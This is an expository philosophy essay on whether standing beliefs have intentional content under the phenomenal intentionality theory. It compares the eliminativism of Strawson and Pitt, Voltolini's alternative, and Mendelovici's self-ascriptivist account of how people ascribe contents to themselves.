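# Standing Beliefs in the Phenomenal Intentionality Theory: Eliminativism and Self-Ascription

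## Standing beliefs and the theory that content comes from consciousness

Ana learned as a child that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and has never changed her mind. Right now she is peeling potatoes and wondering whether there are enough, but a friend who said "Ana thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would still be right. Philosophers call a belief that a person counts as having while not thinking of it a standing belief. Nearly all of anyone's beliefs are standing beliefs at any given moment. They raise a problem for the phenomenal intentionality theory, one of the main current accounts of how mental states come to be about things. The theory holds that all mental content ultimately comes from conscious experience, but nothing in Ana's experience as she peels is about Paris. Philosophers who accept the theory disagree about what, if anything, her belief represents during that time.

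### What a standing belief is

The content of Ana's belief is what it represents, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A French speaker who knows no English can have a belief with the same content. Ana also has an attitude toward that content: she takes it to be true. Someone else might doubt the same content or hope for it. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Angela Mendelovici uses "belief" to mean a state that represents a proposition, involves an acceptance-like attitude toward it, and is cognitive rather than sensory. Without the last condition, seeing that the kettle is on might count as a belief. The problem with standing beliefs comes from the requirement that a belief represent something.

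Suppose the friend now asks Ana where the Eiffel Tower is. A thought with the right content goes through her mind. That thought is an occurrent state, meaning that it is active when she has it. Five minutes earlier she had the standing belief but no such thought. Mendelovici counts the thought and the standing belief as two states rather than two phases of one state, though she adds that nothing depends on this.

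Some philosophers call standing beliefs "dispositional beliefs", and the comparison with dispositions is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Corina, who runs a six-minute mile. This can be true of her while she is asleep, because it concerns what she would do in the right conditions, not what she is doing now. Many philosophers prefer to think of a standing belief as a representation stored in memory, which becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it. The term "standing belief" is compatible with both views.

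"Occurrent" is the more ambiguous word. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, points out that some writers use it to mean conscious and others to mean active, and that a state can be active without being conscious. Suppose someone realises she needs food for a party, pictures a particular market and sets off for it. Her belief that the market sells food influences what she does, though she may never be conscious of it. If "occurrent" means active, that belief is occurrent for the moment, so it is not the kind of belief Ana has about the tower.

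A standing belief also differs from a mere readiness to form a belief. In 1994, the epistemologist Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a person already has, from dispositions to believe, which would yield a belief if the question came up. Ana's belief about the tower is a dispositional belief. But if she were asked whether Ronald McDonald was ever president of the United States, she would say no at once, although she has presumably never considered the matter. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give this example in *Belief* and note that one may want to say that such a person "tacitly" believed all along that he was never president. Audi's distinction allows a more economical description, on which Ana was only disposed to believe this until the question came up.

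There is a good reason to want the economical description. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets would also agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but it is implausible that they have a separate stored belief for each number. Frise adds that memory gives us the potential to represent many things we have never thought of and would find novel, and that it would be absurd to say we already believe them.

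It is less clear exactly where the line falls. On the storage picture, it depends on whether an item with that content is stored. If a standing belief is just a disposition to have certain thoughts, the line is harder to draw, because Ana was also disposed to have the thought about Ronald McDonald. Anyone who explains standing beliefs by the thoughts they would produce must therefore explain what else is present in the Eiffel Tower case.

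### Intentionality and experience

Loosely, intentionality is the feature of mental states by which they are about something or say something, though "about" itself needs explaining. Mendelovici prefers to define intentionality by ostension, that is, by pointing to examples. When we notice our occurrent thoughts and perceptual experiences, we are tempted to describe them as being "of", "about" or "directed at" something, or as "saying" something. Intentionality is whatever feature we notice when we are tempted to describe them this way. Similarly, one might define gold as whatever these nuggets are made of, and find out later what that is.

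Under the definition, an unconscious state that is not open to introspection would still be intentional if it had the same feature as the samples. In *Consciousness and Intentionality*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) leave standing beliefs out of the samples on the grounds that nobody can introspect a standing belief as one can a passing thought, and that a definition by examples should rest on the most directly observable cases. They describe this as a terminological choice, but it means that a philosopher has to find the feature in standing beliefs before calling them intentional. Including them among the samples would have guaranteed that they are.

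The other notion the theory needs is phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it, as there is when someone tastes coffee or has a headache. Phenomenal intentionality is intentionality that experience constitutes by itself. On this view, if Ana has an experience with a certain bluish, triangular character, that is enough for her to represent a blue triangle, without any further link to real triangles.

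Horgan and Tienson (2002) gave this idea an early statement under that name. They were arguing against a picture they called separatism, on which sensations have a felt character but are about nothing, while beliefs and desires are about things but have no felt character of their own. Philosophers have since held versions of the idea that differ a good deal in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), in its revision of May 2026, distinguishes three, using PIT as the abbreviation for the theory:

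- Weak PIT: some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states.
- Moderate PIT: every intentional state either is a phenomenal intentional state or obtains at least partly in virtue of such states.
- Strong PIT: every intentional state is a phenomenal intentional state.

All three are claims about actual intentional states, not all possible ones. Weak PIT claims very little, and many philosophers who would reject the theory as a general account of the mind accept the weak version. The encyclopedia entry uses the name PIT, without a qualifier, only for the moderate version, which most defenders hold.

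One can also state moderate PIT in terms of where representation comes from. A stop sign represents a command to stop only because people take it to, so its representation is derived, meaning that it depends at least partly on other representations. Original intentionality does not derive from any other representation. Moderate PIT is then the claim that all original intentionality is phenomenal and that any other intentionality derives from it. Strong PIT is the view that there is no derived intentionality. Relatively few philosophers hold it, among them David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Mendelovici. Strong PIT is compatible with derived representation if such representation is not a kind of intentionality, and Mendelovici uses the phrase "derived representation" to leave open whether it is.

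One reason to accept the theory is that experience looks sufficient for representation. It is hard to conceive of someone who has a bluish experience without thereby representing blueness, and a brain in a vat with Ana's experiences would seem to take the world to be much as she does, whatever its causal surroundings. The other main reason is that rival theories appear to assign the wrong contents. Tracking theories explain content by what a state detects or carries information about. Mendelovici and Bourget object that experiences of red track something like a disposition to reflect light of around 650 nanometres, but represent a vivid, warm quality. Functional role theories explain content by a state's causal relations to other states, to stimuli and to behaviour. Mendelovici and Bourget object that one can swap two objects throughout an interpretation of a person's mental symbols without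 changing any truth value or entailment, even though some of the symbols then stand for different things.

All of these arguments can be disputed. A tracking theorist can reply that redness is not as it appears, and many philosophers doubt that abstract thoughts have a felt character rich enough to fix their contents. A different limitation matters more for standing beliefs. The arguments that experience is sufficient for content use conscious states as their examples, so they do not by themselves show where the content of other mental states comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenal intentionality, Horgan and Tienson's main argument has this limitation and establishes only weak PIT. To show that all content comes from experience, and not just some of it, a defender has to deal with the states that seem to have content without any accompanying experience.

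### Why standing beliefs are a problem

Ana's belief about the tower is such a state. We would ordinarily say that it represents that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Yet there is nothing it is like for her to have it while she is thinking about potatoes. If both claims are true, strong PIT is false, because the belief is an intentional state but not a phenomenal one. Moderate PIT could still be true, but its defenders have to explain how a state that involves no experience gets its content from states that do. Tracking and functional role theorists do not face these problems, because a stored state can carry information or play its part in reasoning whether or not anyone is conscious of it.

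Ana's ability to call the belief to mind whenever she likes does not show that she had it beforehand, because what she finds when she does so is an occurrent thought. Mendelovici compares the situation to a refrigerator light, which is on every time one opens the door to check. Introspection cannot rule out that a belief is there only when we look for it.

One drastic solution is to say that people believe something only while they are thinking of it. H. H. Price considered this view in *The Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures, using his own belief that Rome was founded in 753 BC. He had held it for many years but seldom thought of it. If believing required thinking of the proposition, he argued, we would lose most or all of our beliefs every time we fell asleep. Another objection, which Frise sets out and then questions, appeals to simplicity. If you put your phone in your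 pocket and reach for it when it rings an hour later, it is simpler to suppose that you went on believing it was there than that the belief vanished and formed again.

These reasons support the claim that something persists better than they support the claim that what persists has content of its own. We need some lasting state to explain why you reach for the right pocket, but it takes a further argument to show that this state is about your phone in the sense in which a conscious thought is. The dispute within PIT is largely over this further step.

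### Inflate, derive or eliminate

Defenders of PIT can respond in three ways to an apparently intentional state with no matching experience. Inflationism is the view that the state is conscious after all and gets its content from an experience the critic has overlooked. Derivativism is the view that experience alone does not constitute the state's content, but that the state has real intentionality derived from conscious states. Eliminativism is the view that the state either does not exist or is not intentional. Defenders of strong PIT can choose only inflationism or eliminativism, since they deny that there is any derived intentionality.

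Inflating is the most popular response for conscious thoughts about abstract matters, but not for standing beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenal intentionality, Bourget and Mendelovici, who have a stake in the debate, report that as far as they can tell, nobody claims that standing beliefs or other standing attitudes are phenomenal intentional states. Elsewhere they call the inflationist strategy a "nonstarter" here. The strategy is coherent, though. Several defenders of PIT, including Pitt and Bourget, think that some unconscious occurrent states may involve experiences the subject is unaware of. Blindsight, in which people respond to things they report not seeing, is a candidate. Extending this to standing beliefs would mean supposing that Ana has a hidden experience for each of the thousands of things she believes, all at the same time and even while she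 sleeps. It is hard to see what evidence could support this, or why anyone would suppose it except to save the theory.

So the remaining choice is whether to derive the content of standing beliefs from consciousness or to eliminate it. John Searle and Uriah Kriegel are derivativists. Searle appeals to a person's dispositions to have conscious states, and Kriegel to what an ideal interpreter would ascribe to her. Galen Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici are eliminativists, though Mendelovici adds that people can still represent such contents, in a derived way, by ascribing them to themselves. The encyclopedia entry allows that the disagreement may be partly terminological, because most participants agree that a standing belief involves some disposition to have conscious states and differ over whether to call that disposition intentional.

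An eliminativist about the intentionality of standing beliefs can agree that Ana believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They deny only that this belief is an intentional state while she peels potatoes. The label makes this view easy to confuse with Paul Churchland's more famous eliminativism, which goes further. Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday psychology is a false theory that neuroscience will replace, so strictly speaking nobody believes anything.

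## The case that standing beliefs have no intentionality

The idea that nothing with content stays in the mind between thoughts goes back at least to John Locke. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he held that ideas are actual perceptions that cease to exist when nobody perceives them. He therefore treated the description of memory as a storehouse of ideas as a figure of speech. For him, to have an idea in memory is to have a power to revive an earlier perception, along with a sense of having had it before. Until then, the idea is "actually nowhere". Locke was discussing ideas, but his account extends easily to beliefs. On this view, while Ana peels potatoes, she has the power to think that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but nothing about Paris is in her mind until she uses that power.

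Franz Brentano, often credited with introducing the modern notion of intentionality, went further. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) he considered four arguments for unconscious mental states and rejected them all. Kriegel has objected that Brentano missed the most influential argument, that we need unconscious states to explain behaviour. For example, a standing desire to be happy may explain much of what someone does on days when she never thinks about happiness. Kriegel expects that Brentano would have called this explanation physiological rather than mental, and attributes this to Brentano's mind-body dualism, which a modern reader can drop.

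Mendelovici (2020), in *Brentano on Phenomenal and Transitive Consciousness, Unconscious Consciousness, and Phenomenal Intentionality*, doubts that dropping dualism would be enough. For Brentano, a mental state contains its object within itself, as its content. A brain state does not do this merely by being caused by something outside it or by being a sign of that thing. She also finds his position more reasonable than it sounds. To explain behaviour we need states that carry information and play certain roles in processing, but it is not clear that we need states of awareness of which nobody is aware. Brentano was denying only the latter. Her defence works only if "mental" has Brentano's narrow sense, but later eliminativists also explain behaviour by appeal to something without content.

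### Strawson on dispositions

Galen Strawson developed his view in a series of papers, including *Real Intentionality 3* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him from that year: "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." For Strawson, to have a belief is to be disposed to be in such a state. In a draft, *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, he agrees that he has thousands of beliefs about things he is not conscious of, and denies only that having them puts him in any state with content about those things.

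Strawson's reason concerns the nature of dispositions. Someone may be disposed to say yes when asked whether grass is green. We can say which disposition this is only by mentioning the proposition that grass is green, but it does not follow that the disposition itself has that content. In *Real Intentionality v.2*, Strawson compares thinking that it does to thinking that an object's disposition to cause experiences of red is itself red, or that a fragile object already has some breaking in it.

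These comparisons show that a disposition need not share the features of what it produces, but it still can. A poison is harmful even in the bottle, because being harmful just is being apt to do harm. So we still need to know whether having content is more like breaking or more like being harmful, which the comparisons don't settle.

Many philosophers would locate a standing belief's content in whatever underlies the disposition in the brain, which they think of as a stored representation, rather than in the disposition itself. In *Real Intentionality v.2* Strawson gives this option one bracketed sentence, which says he thinks nobody will want it. In the draft he answers it more fully by imagining a brain scanner with a switch. One position displays everything experiential going on in a brain, and the other displays everything non-experiential, down to the physics. His main example is a man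 in dreamless sleep, but he says the result is much the same for people who are awake. Pointed at Ana, the scanner would show an experience of potatoes in the first position and a great deal of chemistry in the second. Strawson claims that none of the chemistry has mental content in itself, any more than a CD has musical content in itself.

Strawson also asks us to suppose that surgeons implant a hard disk under your ribs and connect it, so that the atomic number of platinum comes to mind as readily as anything you learned at school. Before the disk is connected, the information on it has no mental content. If dispositional states can have such content, it is hard to deny that the disk acquires it when connected, even if you feel nothing. Strawson thinks this should worry his opponents, but it will not worry a functional role theorist, who would say that connecting the disk is what makes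 it part of your memory.

In the draft, Strawson also considers the objection that we often act directly on a belief without any conscious thought, so the belief seems to need content to explain the action. He answers that if an explanatory role is enough for content, then robots and pocket calculators have contentful states too. Jerry Fodor, whose email on the subject Strawson quotes, was willing to accept something like this. His default assumption was that a robot's thought that it is raining need not differ from his own. Neither gives the other a reason to change his view. Strawson acknowledges this, saying of the claim that all mental content is experiential, "I'm not really going to argue for this view". Arias Domínguez (2019), in *¿Es la conciencia fenoménica una condición necesaria*, objects that Strawson's and Searle's arguments for tying representation to consciousness depend on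 implicit premises.

The positive half of Strawson's view faces a separate objection. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that someone can believe a proposition without any disposition to judge that it is true. If so, having a belief cannot simply consist in being disposed to have the matching thought. Schiller is arguing against the view that such dispositions carry a belief's content, but the objection applies equally to the view that the belief is the disposition and has no content.

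### Where Pitt and Voltolini differ from him

David Pitt reaches the same conclusion more directly. In *The Quality of Thought* (2024), he defends the strong version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, on which a state must be phenomenal to be intentional. Standing beliefs are not phenomenal, so they are not intentional. Pitt uses the same requirement against Searle, who holds that unconscious intentional states are dispositions to have conscious ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitt maintains that Searle himself accepts the requirement and so contradicts himself. This criticism is fair only if Searle does accept it. As the entry reconstructs Searle's argument, he requires only that an intentional state be conscious or be a disposition to have conscious states, which is consistent with his view of unconscious states.

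The strong requirement therefore needs its own support. Pitt's best-known argument for it starts from self-knowledge. Without inference, we can distinguish a thought from other mental states and from other thoughts, and identify which thought we are having. He argues that this is possible only if each thought has its own phenomenal character and this character constitutes its content. Even if he is right, the argument covers only thoughts we know in this immediate way. Ana does not know her belief about the tower in this way until it becomes a thought, so nothing follows about what the belief is like before then.

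Pitt and Strawson agree that content requires experience, but they disagree about whether a subject can have an experience without being aware of it. Pitt thinks this is possible, so he can say that an unconscious belief might be intentional while it is active, as when the shopper's belief that the market sells food is guiding her. Strawson cannot say this because, as Alberto Voltolini reports, he regards a qualitative state that nobody is aware of as a contradiction in terms.

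Voltolini (2023), in *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, agrees that standing beliefs are not experiences, but he concludes that they are intentional states that are not mental. He first rejects Brentano's idea that intentionality is what makes something mental. On one traditional view, a proposition about Mont Blanc has the mountain as a constituent, so it is about something, yet it is not a mental state. A stomach ache is mental, but Voltolini thinks it is not about anything. He argues that the common feature of mental states is that they are experiences. On his view, standing beliefs are therefore not mental, but they are intentional in exactly the same way as conscious thoughts.

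Voltolini thinks non-mental states can help explain what people do. Suppose someone closes a mathematics book in frustration, partly because of the content of a very hard theorem and partly because of a standing desire to be the best mathematician in the world. The theorem helps explain the action although it is not a mental state. He concludes that the desire can do so too, even if it is not mental either.

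So Voltolini is not an eliminativist about the content of standing beliefs. Even if they are not experiences, it follows that they lack content only if content depends on experience, as the phenomenal intentionality theory holds. Voltolini rejects that claim, partly because of cases of unconscious perception. In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan described a patient with hemineglect, a condition in which people fail to notice one side of what they see. The patient was shown two pictures of a house, one with flames on the left, and reported no difference between them, but preferred to live in the house that was not on fire. The case shows that unnoticed information can guide a choice. An eliminativist will accept that but deny that the information amounts to intentionality, as Mendelovici does with Kriegel's examples.

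### Mendelovici's argument in steps

Mendelovici's case is the most developed. She set it out in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), which defends the strong version of the theory, and has added to it since. One can reconstruct her argument as follows.

1. Introspection never reveals a standing belief. It reveals only the occurrent thought that we have when we look for one.
2. So any reason for thinking that a standing belief has content must come from somewhere else, such as its causes, its function or its links to conscious states.
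3. Causal and functional relations cannot create content.
4. Nor can they pass content from a conscious state to an unconscious one.
5. Therefore standing beliefs are not intentional states.

The contents that people ascribe to themselves do not affect the conclusion, because Mendelovici counts them as derived representation rather than intentionality.

### What introspection leaves open

Mendelovici illustrates the first step with a refrigerator light, which can seem to be always on because it is on whenever we look. She argues that introspection cannot rule out a similar "refrigerator light illusion" about beliefs, though she does not think we are under one. Her own view is that standing beliefs have only the contents we ascribe to them ourselves.

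She is right about the limits of introspection, but they favour neither side. Looking inward, Ana would find the same thought about the tower whether she had held a contentful belief all along or only had a disposition. We could leave a camera inside a real refrigerator, but the closest we can come with beliefs is to infer what is there from what people do and remember. As with the phone in the pocket, such inferences support the existence of a lasting state but do not show that it has content.

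The point about introspection also applies to conscious beliefs. In Mendelovici's example, someone consciously believes that the argument from illusion, an old argument in the philosophy of perception, is terrible. At that moment, the person may have in mind only the argument's name and a vague idea of what it concerns, and may not find the rest of the belief's content by introspection. Anyone who refuses to credit standing beliefs with content that we cannot find by introspection should apply the same standard to conscious beliefs. Mendelovici does, and she holds that most of the content we ordinarily attribute to our thoughts is not phenomenal content.

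### Whether causes and functions can create content

Her objection to tracking and functional role theories is partly that they predict the wrong contents for conscious states, such as experiences of red. According to *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Christopher Stratman's (2021) review of the book with the same title, she regards these wrong predictions as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that tracking relations and functional roles are the wrong kind of ingredient for intentionality. It is unclear why a state should represent anything just because it plays a certain role among other states, or how merely tracking something could make it available to a person to think about or reason with.

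Strawson supports the same step more specifically by arguing that carrying information about something is not enough to be about it. Every effect carries information about its cause, so ripples and kicked footballs would otherwise be about things as well. "If any photo has it, so does any photon," Strawson writes. Each state would also be about far too much. The trace in Ana's brain carries information about the tower, but also about the page where she read of it, the light reflected from the page and the activity in her optic nerve. Something has to pick out the tower. When Ana consciously thinks about it, Strawson argues, her experience includes her taking the thought to be about the tower. This taking, which the trace lacks, picks out the tower when combined with the right causal history.

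Defenders of tracking theories reply by adding conditions, such as that a state represents only what it has the biological function of carrying information about, or that it must be capable of misrepresenting. Strawson answers that such conditions reflect human interests rather than a deep division in nature, and that they exclude possible cases. A creature that could observe the weather but never act on what it observed could still represent rain, and get it wrong, even though this would not help it survive. The example counts against the view that content always requires a useful function, but it leaves open whether a useful function can be enough for content.

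There are two reasons to doubt that this step gets Mendelovici to her conclusion. The first is that the phenomenal intentionality theory does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory is strictly compatible with tracking and functional role theories, because consciousness itself might turn out to consist in tracking or in a functional role. In that case, some tracking relations or functional roles would create content. The claim that they never can is therefore an additional claim about consciousness, which many philosophers and scientists would reject.

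The other reason is that the problem of too many contents arises for states considered apart from consciousness. Ana's memory trace leads to conscious thoughts about the tower, not about her optic nerve. A derivativist can say that these thoughts make the tower the content of the trace as well. Strawson's argument does not address this reply, because he sets derived intentionality aside at the start of *Real Intentionality v.2* as of no great philosophical interest. The case against derivativism has to come from the remaining step.

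### Whether content can be passed on

Mendelovici grants that derivativism may give the answers we expect in every case. But she objects that intentionality is "just not the kind of thing that can be passed around" (quoted from her book by Stratman). She thinks the mechanisms that derivativists propose are not sufficient to produce new instances of it.

Put like that, it sounds more like a denial of derivativism than an argument against it. *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* has something closer to an argument. There Mendelovici considers things outside the mind, such as stop signs, that plainly get their content from elsewhere. If someone explaining a robbery over dinner says "let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car", then it does. In these cases, ascribing a content to something is enough to give it that content, and she says that arguably nothing else is. This also gives her a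 reply to Kriegel's ideal interpreter. If she decides that her pen stands for the person with the longest hair on Earth, it does for her and for anyone who goes along with it, but not for other people or for cats. By the same reasoning, an interpreter who ascribed a content to Ana would not thereby make it a content for Ana.

This is a real argument, but it generalises from a narrow range of cases. A salt shaker has no connection with a getaway car until somebody declares that it stands for one, so it is not surprising that it represents the car only because of the declaration. Ana's stored state is already connected with her thoughts about the tower, because earlier thoughts helped to form it and it leads to later ones. The examples of signs and salt shakers do not show that this connection is irrelevant to whether the state has intentionality, so a further argument is needed.

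The phrase "passed around" also makes derivativism sound stranger than it is. Aristotle observed that we call food healthy because it produces health in people. Similarly, a derivativist can say that Ana's belief is about the tower because of the thoughts it tends to produce, without supposing that anything moves from the thoughts to the belief, just as no health moves from people into food. But the comparison also helps the eliminativist, because being healthy is a different condition in food than in a person. If the aboutness of a standing belief is related in this way to the aboutness of a thought, it looks like a different feature with the same name.

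Stratman raises the opposite worry, that Mendelovici's own view makes intentionality too easy to switch on and off. On her view, his belief that he must collect his daughter from school at three is intentional when he forms it, stops being intentional when he turns to other work, and becomes intentional again when he checks the time. He finds it mysterious that intentionality should switch on and off like this when it cannot pass from one state to another. Mendelovici has a reasonable reply. She counts the passing thought and the standing belief as two states, so no single state has to switch. And if intentionality is a kind of consciousness, it will come and go with conscious thoughts. What makes a thought conscious is hard to explain, but that difficulty is not specific to her view.

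### What the definition settles

Mendelovici defines intentionality by pointing to examples, all of which are conscious states. Stratman suggests that this biases the definition towards Mendelovici's conclusion and may make the dispute merely verbal. The charge is too strong as it stands, because the definition allows unconscious states to be intentional if they have the feature that the examples share. A tracking theorist could accept the definition, argue that the feature is a tracking relation, and conclude that standing beliefs have it.

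The complaint still has some force. We pick the samples by introspection, which reaches only conscious states, so the samples were bound to be conscious. If people collected all their samples of gold from riverbeds, where it is easiest to spot, every piece would be worn smooth by water, but it would be a mistake to conclude that gold is smooth by nature. Similarly, the fact that every sample of intentionality is conscious gives us no reason to think that intentionality requires consciousness.

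It may also be unclear which feature the samples pick out. When Ana consciously thinks that the tower is in Paris, the thought presents something to her, and it is also true. Her standing belief presents nothing to her while she peels, but we would ordinarily call it true as well. So the belief seems to lack the feature if the feature is presenting something to her, but to have it if the feature is being true or false. We could mean either when we say that a thought "says something", and pointing at the thought doesn't settle which, because the thought has both.

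Mendelovici therefore relies on her theory that intentionality is a kind of phenomenal consciousness, rather than on the definition. If the theory is true, it follows immediately that standing beliefs have no intentionality. It also follows that content cannot be passed to a standing belief, since there is nothing it is like to be in one and nothing can make such a state an experience. But the claim that content cannot be passed on was supposed to be a reason to prefer her theory to derivativism. If the theory is the only support for that claim, the reasoning is circular.

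She does have one argument that does not depend on the theory. When people give something a content by ascription, that content is relative to the ascriber and may be indeterminate. She holds that the contents of paradigm intentional states have neither feature, which suggests that derived representation is a different kind of thing. This may well be true of stop signs and salt shakers, but it counts against derivativism about standing beliefs only if they too must get their contents by ascription. A derivativist who appeals to Ana's dispositions will deny that, because what Ana is disposed to think does not depend on who is interpreting her.

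## How self-ascription gives standing beliefs their contents

Mendelovici also explains standing beliefs by what people are disposed to think, specifically by their disposition to take themselves to have certain contents. Suppose Ana would accept, if the question came up, that she believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. According to Mendelovici, this disposition makes it true that Ana believes it now, while she peels potatoes. Mendelovici calls this view self-ascriptivism. In her terms, the disposition gives Ana's belief derived representation, not intentionality.

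### From stop signs to people

Mendelovici, in *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions* (2020), argues for the view from cases outside the mind. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Necessarily, if someone ascribes a content to a thing, that thing derivatively represents the content for her.
2. People sometimes ascribe contents to their own thoughts, to their internal states or to themselves as a whole.
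3. Therefore, people's thoughts, internal states or selves sometimes derivatively represent contents for them.

She calls the first premise Ascriptivism. To ascribe a content to something is to take it to mean or stand for that content. One way to do this is to declare it, as when the diner lets the salt shaker stand for the getaway car. Most ascriptions are less explicit. Few drivers helped decide what stop signs mean, but drivers go along with the convention, and Mendelovici (2021), in *Singular Experiences (With and Without Objects)*, counts that as ascribing. A driver can ascribe this meaning without constantly thinking about it, as long as she would accept, if asked, that the sign means "stop".

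Mendelovici illustrates the words "for her" with stop signs. If she mistakenly thought that they meant "go", she says, they would mean "go" for her. She compares this to personal value. If Ana treasures a pebble from a beach, the pebble is valuable to Ana, whatever anyone else thinks of it.

Mendelovici can say that a driver who takes stop signs to mean "go" is wrong about their public meaning. She allows that signs also have this kind of meaning, and she treats it as an abstraction from what people in a community, or the relevant authorities, take the signs to mean. When Ana ascribes a content to herself, however, there is no public meaning for her to get wrong.

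Ascriptivism says only that ascribing a content is sufficient for derived representation. That is enough for the argument, but Mendelovici also wants to say that standing beliefs have no content except what we ascribe to ourselves, which requires ascription to be necessary too. She supports the necessity claim with the example of a road sign she doesn't recognise, which means nothing to her even though it may mean something to other people.

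In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, a review of Mendelovici's 2018 book, Woodward (2019) points out that the book's official definition also gives only a sufficient condition. The definition therefore allows that something else both gives Ana's belief its content and disposes her to ascribe that content to herself. A stored representation of where the tower is could do both. Mendelovici does mean to rule this out, but the road sign example doesn't support her here, just as the salt shaker example didn't earlier, because a memory of the tower is already connected with Ana's thoughts.

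### Cashing out a thought

The second premise is that people ascribe contents to themselves and their thoughts. Mendelovici's evidence is that we usually mean more by a conscious thought than goes through our minds when we have it. Take the thought that the mental supervenes on the physical, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Someone thinking this may be aware only of the word "supervenes", an image of one thing above another and a vague sense of dependence. But if you ask her what she means, she can give the definition.

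Mendelovici calls a thought that spells out another content in this way a cashing out thought. In her simplest example, you think that George is a bachelor and ask yourself what you mean by "bachelor". You might then think, "by bachelor I mean unmarried man", and so ascribe the content "unmarried man" to the content "bachelor". She holds that you count as ascribing it even if you never have this thought, as long as you would have it after enough reflection.

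On this view, we save effort by doing most of our thinking with short stand-ins for longer contents, and we can retrieve the longer contents when we need them. Mendelovici adds that a stand-in can have its own inferential connections, so we can reason with "bachelor" without going through the definition each time.

We can ascribe a content directly or indirectly. Ana might take "the Eiffel Tower" to mean the description "the tall iron tower built for the 1889 exhibition". This ascription is direct, because the content she ascribes is part of the thought she uses to ascribe it. Or she might mean whatever object fits that description, in which case she ascribes the tower itself. This ascription is indirect, and it lets people represent things that they could not bring into consciousness. For example, a patient can mean by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it, even if she could not define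 it herself.

Indirect ascription also lets a person's surroundings affect what she represents. Suppose two people are alike in every internal respect, and each uses "water" to mean the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers nearby. If different liquids fill their rivers, their thoughts represent different substances. This presupposes an account of how descriptions pick out objects. Mendelovici acknowledges the need for one and tries to supply it elsewhere.

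Cashing out thoughts need contents of their own. If they always got these from further cashing out thoughts, there would be an infinite regress, so Mendelovici says that they get them from experience. A person can therefore ascribe only what she can consciously represent, or what she can pick out by consciously representing something else. Self-ascriptivism thus fits with the phenomenal intentionality theory, because every derived content ultimately depends on contents that someone could have in experience.

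But these conscious thoughts may never occur. Ana might never think about what she means by "bachelor". Strawson argued that a disposition need not have the content of the thoughts it would produce, and Mendelovici denies that a conscious state can pass its content to an unconscious one. So why should a disposition to ascribe a content count as ascribing it?

Mendelovici answers that signs work this way. A driver takes stop signs to mean "stop" even when she isn't thinking about them. But taking signs to mean something while not thinking about them is itself a standing attitude, the kind of state self-ascriptivism is supposed to explain. To avoid a circle, Mendelovici has to say, as she does, that such tacit acceptance might be only a disposition. In that case, a disposition to have conscious thoughts can by itself be enough to give something a content. This brings her close to Searle, who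 explains the content of standing beliefs this way. They still disagree about which disposition matters and whether the result is intentionality.

### The definition at work

Mendelovici gave her fullest definition in the 2018 book, and Woodward quotes it in his notes. A person derivatively represents a content C+ for herself if she meets two conditions:

1. She is disposed to accept, on sufficient reflection, that she has a state with some content C.
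2. Either C is the same content as C+, or she takes C to mean C+.

To take C to mean C+ is to be disposed, on sufficient reflection, to have cashing-out thoughts that together specify that C cashes out into C+.

Suppose Ana has known George for years but is not thinking about him now. If she did think about it, she would accept that she has a state with the content "George is a bachelor", so she meets the first condition. She would also cash out "bachelor" as "unmarried man", so she meets the second. Ana therefore represents that George is an unmarried man. She also represents the simpler content that he is a bachelor, since C+ can be the same as C. She represents both contents even when she is not thinking about George, because this depends only on what she is disposed to think.

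The definition does not specify how much reflection is sufficient, so the content of a belief can be indeterminate. Ana might sometimes cash out "bachelor" as "unmarried man" and sometimes as "man available for marriage". Suppose George has never married but has lived happily with the same partner for twenty years. Ana's belief is then true if she means "unmarried man" and false if she means "man available for marriage", and there may be no fact about which she means. Mendelovici thinks this is the right result because it is often indeterminate exactly what we mean, and that seems correct about "bachelor".

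A more serious problem is that reflection can produce new beliefs as well as reveal old ones. The definition implies that Ana represented all along that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, although on Audi's distinction she was only disposed to believe it. Mendelovici could accept this result without attributing endless stored beliefs to Ana, because her theory does not require a stored state for each belief.

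The same result is harder to accept for things Ana would have to work out. If she has never multiplied 17 by 24, a minute's reflection would still lead her to accept that she has a state with the content that the answer is 408. It would be odd to conclude that she believed this before she did the multiplication. The definition could avoid this by requiring her to accept that she already had the state, or by excluding reflection that involves calculating, but it currently does neither.

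### Why the whole person has the content

When Ana consciously thinks that George is a bachelor, she can ascribe "unmarried man" to the content passing through her mind. When she has only the standing belief, no such content is passing through her mind, so Mendelovici concludes that Ana ascribes the belief's content to herself as a whole.

She compares this to the theme of a book. The words in a novel stand for things, but the novel as a whole may also have a theme or a moral that no sentence expresses. The theme is part of the book's overall meaning, but the book does not stand for it in the way that the word "dog" stands for dogs. Similarly, the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is one of Ana's contents, but Ana does not stand for it.

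The analogy helps show how something can have a content without containing a symbol for it, but it is less helpful in explaining where the content comes from. Mendelovici says that a book's theme comes from our ascriptions and asks where else it could come from. One answer is that it comes from the book's sentences, since we would tell a reader who took *Moby-Dick* to be a plea for lower taxes to look at the text again. People give the sentences their meanings, so the theme is still derived, but it seems to depend on those meanings as well as on what readers take the book to be about. A derivativist could also use the analogy, and say that Ana's standing beliefs depend on the contents of her thoughts as a theme depends on sentences.

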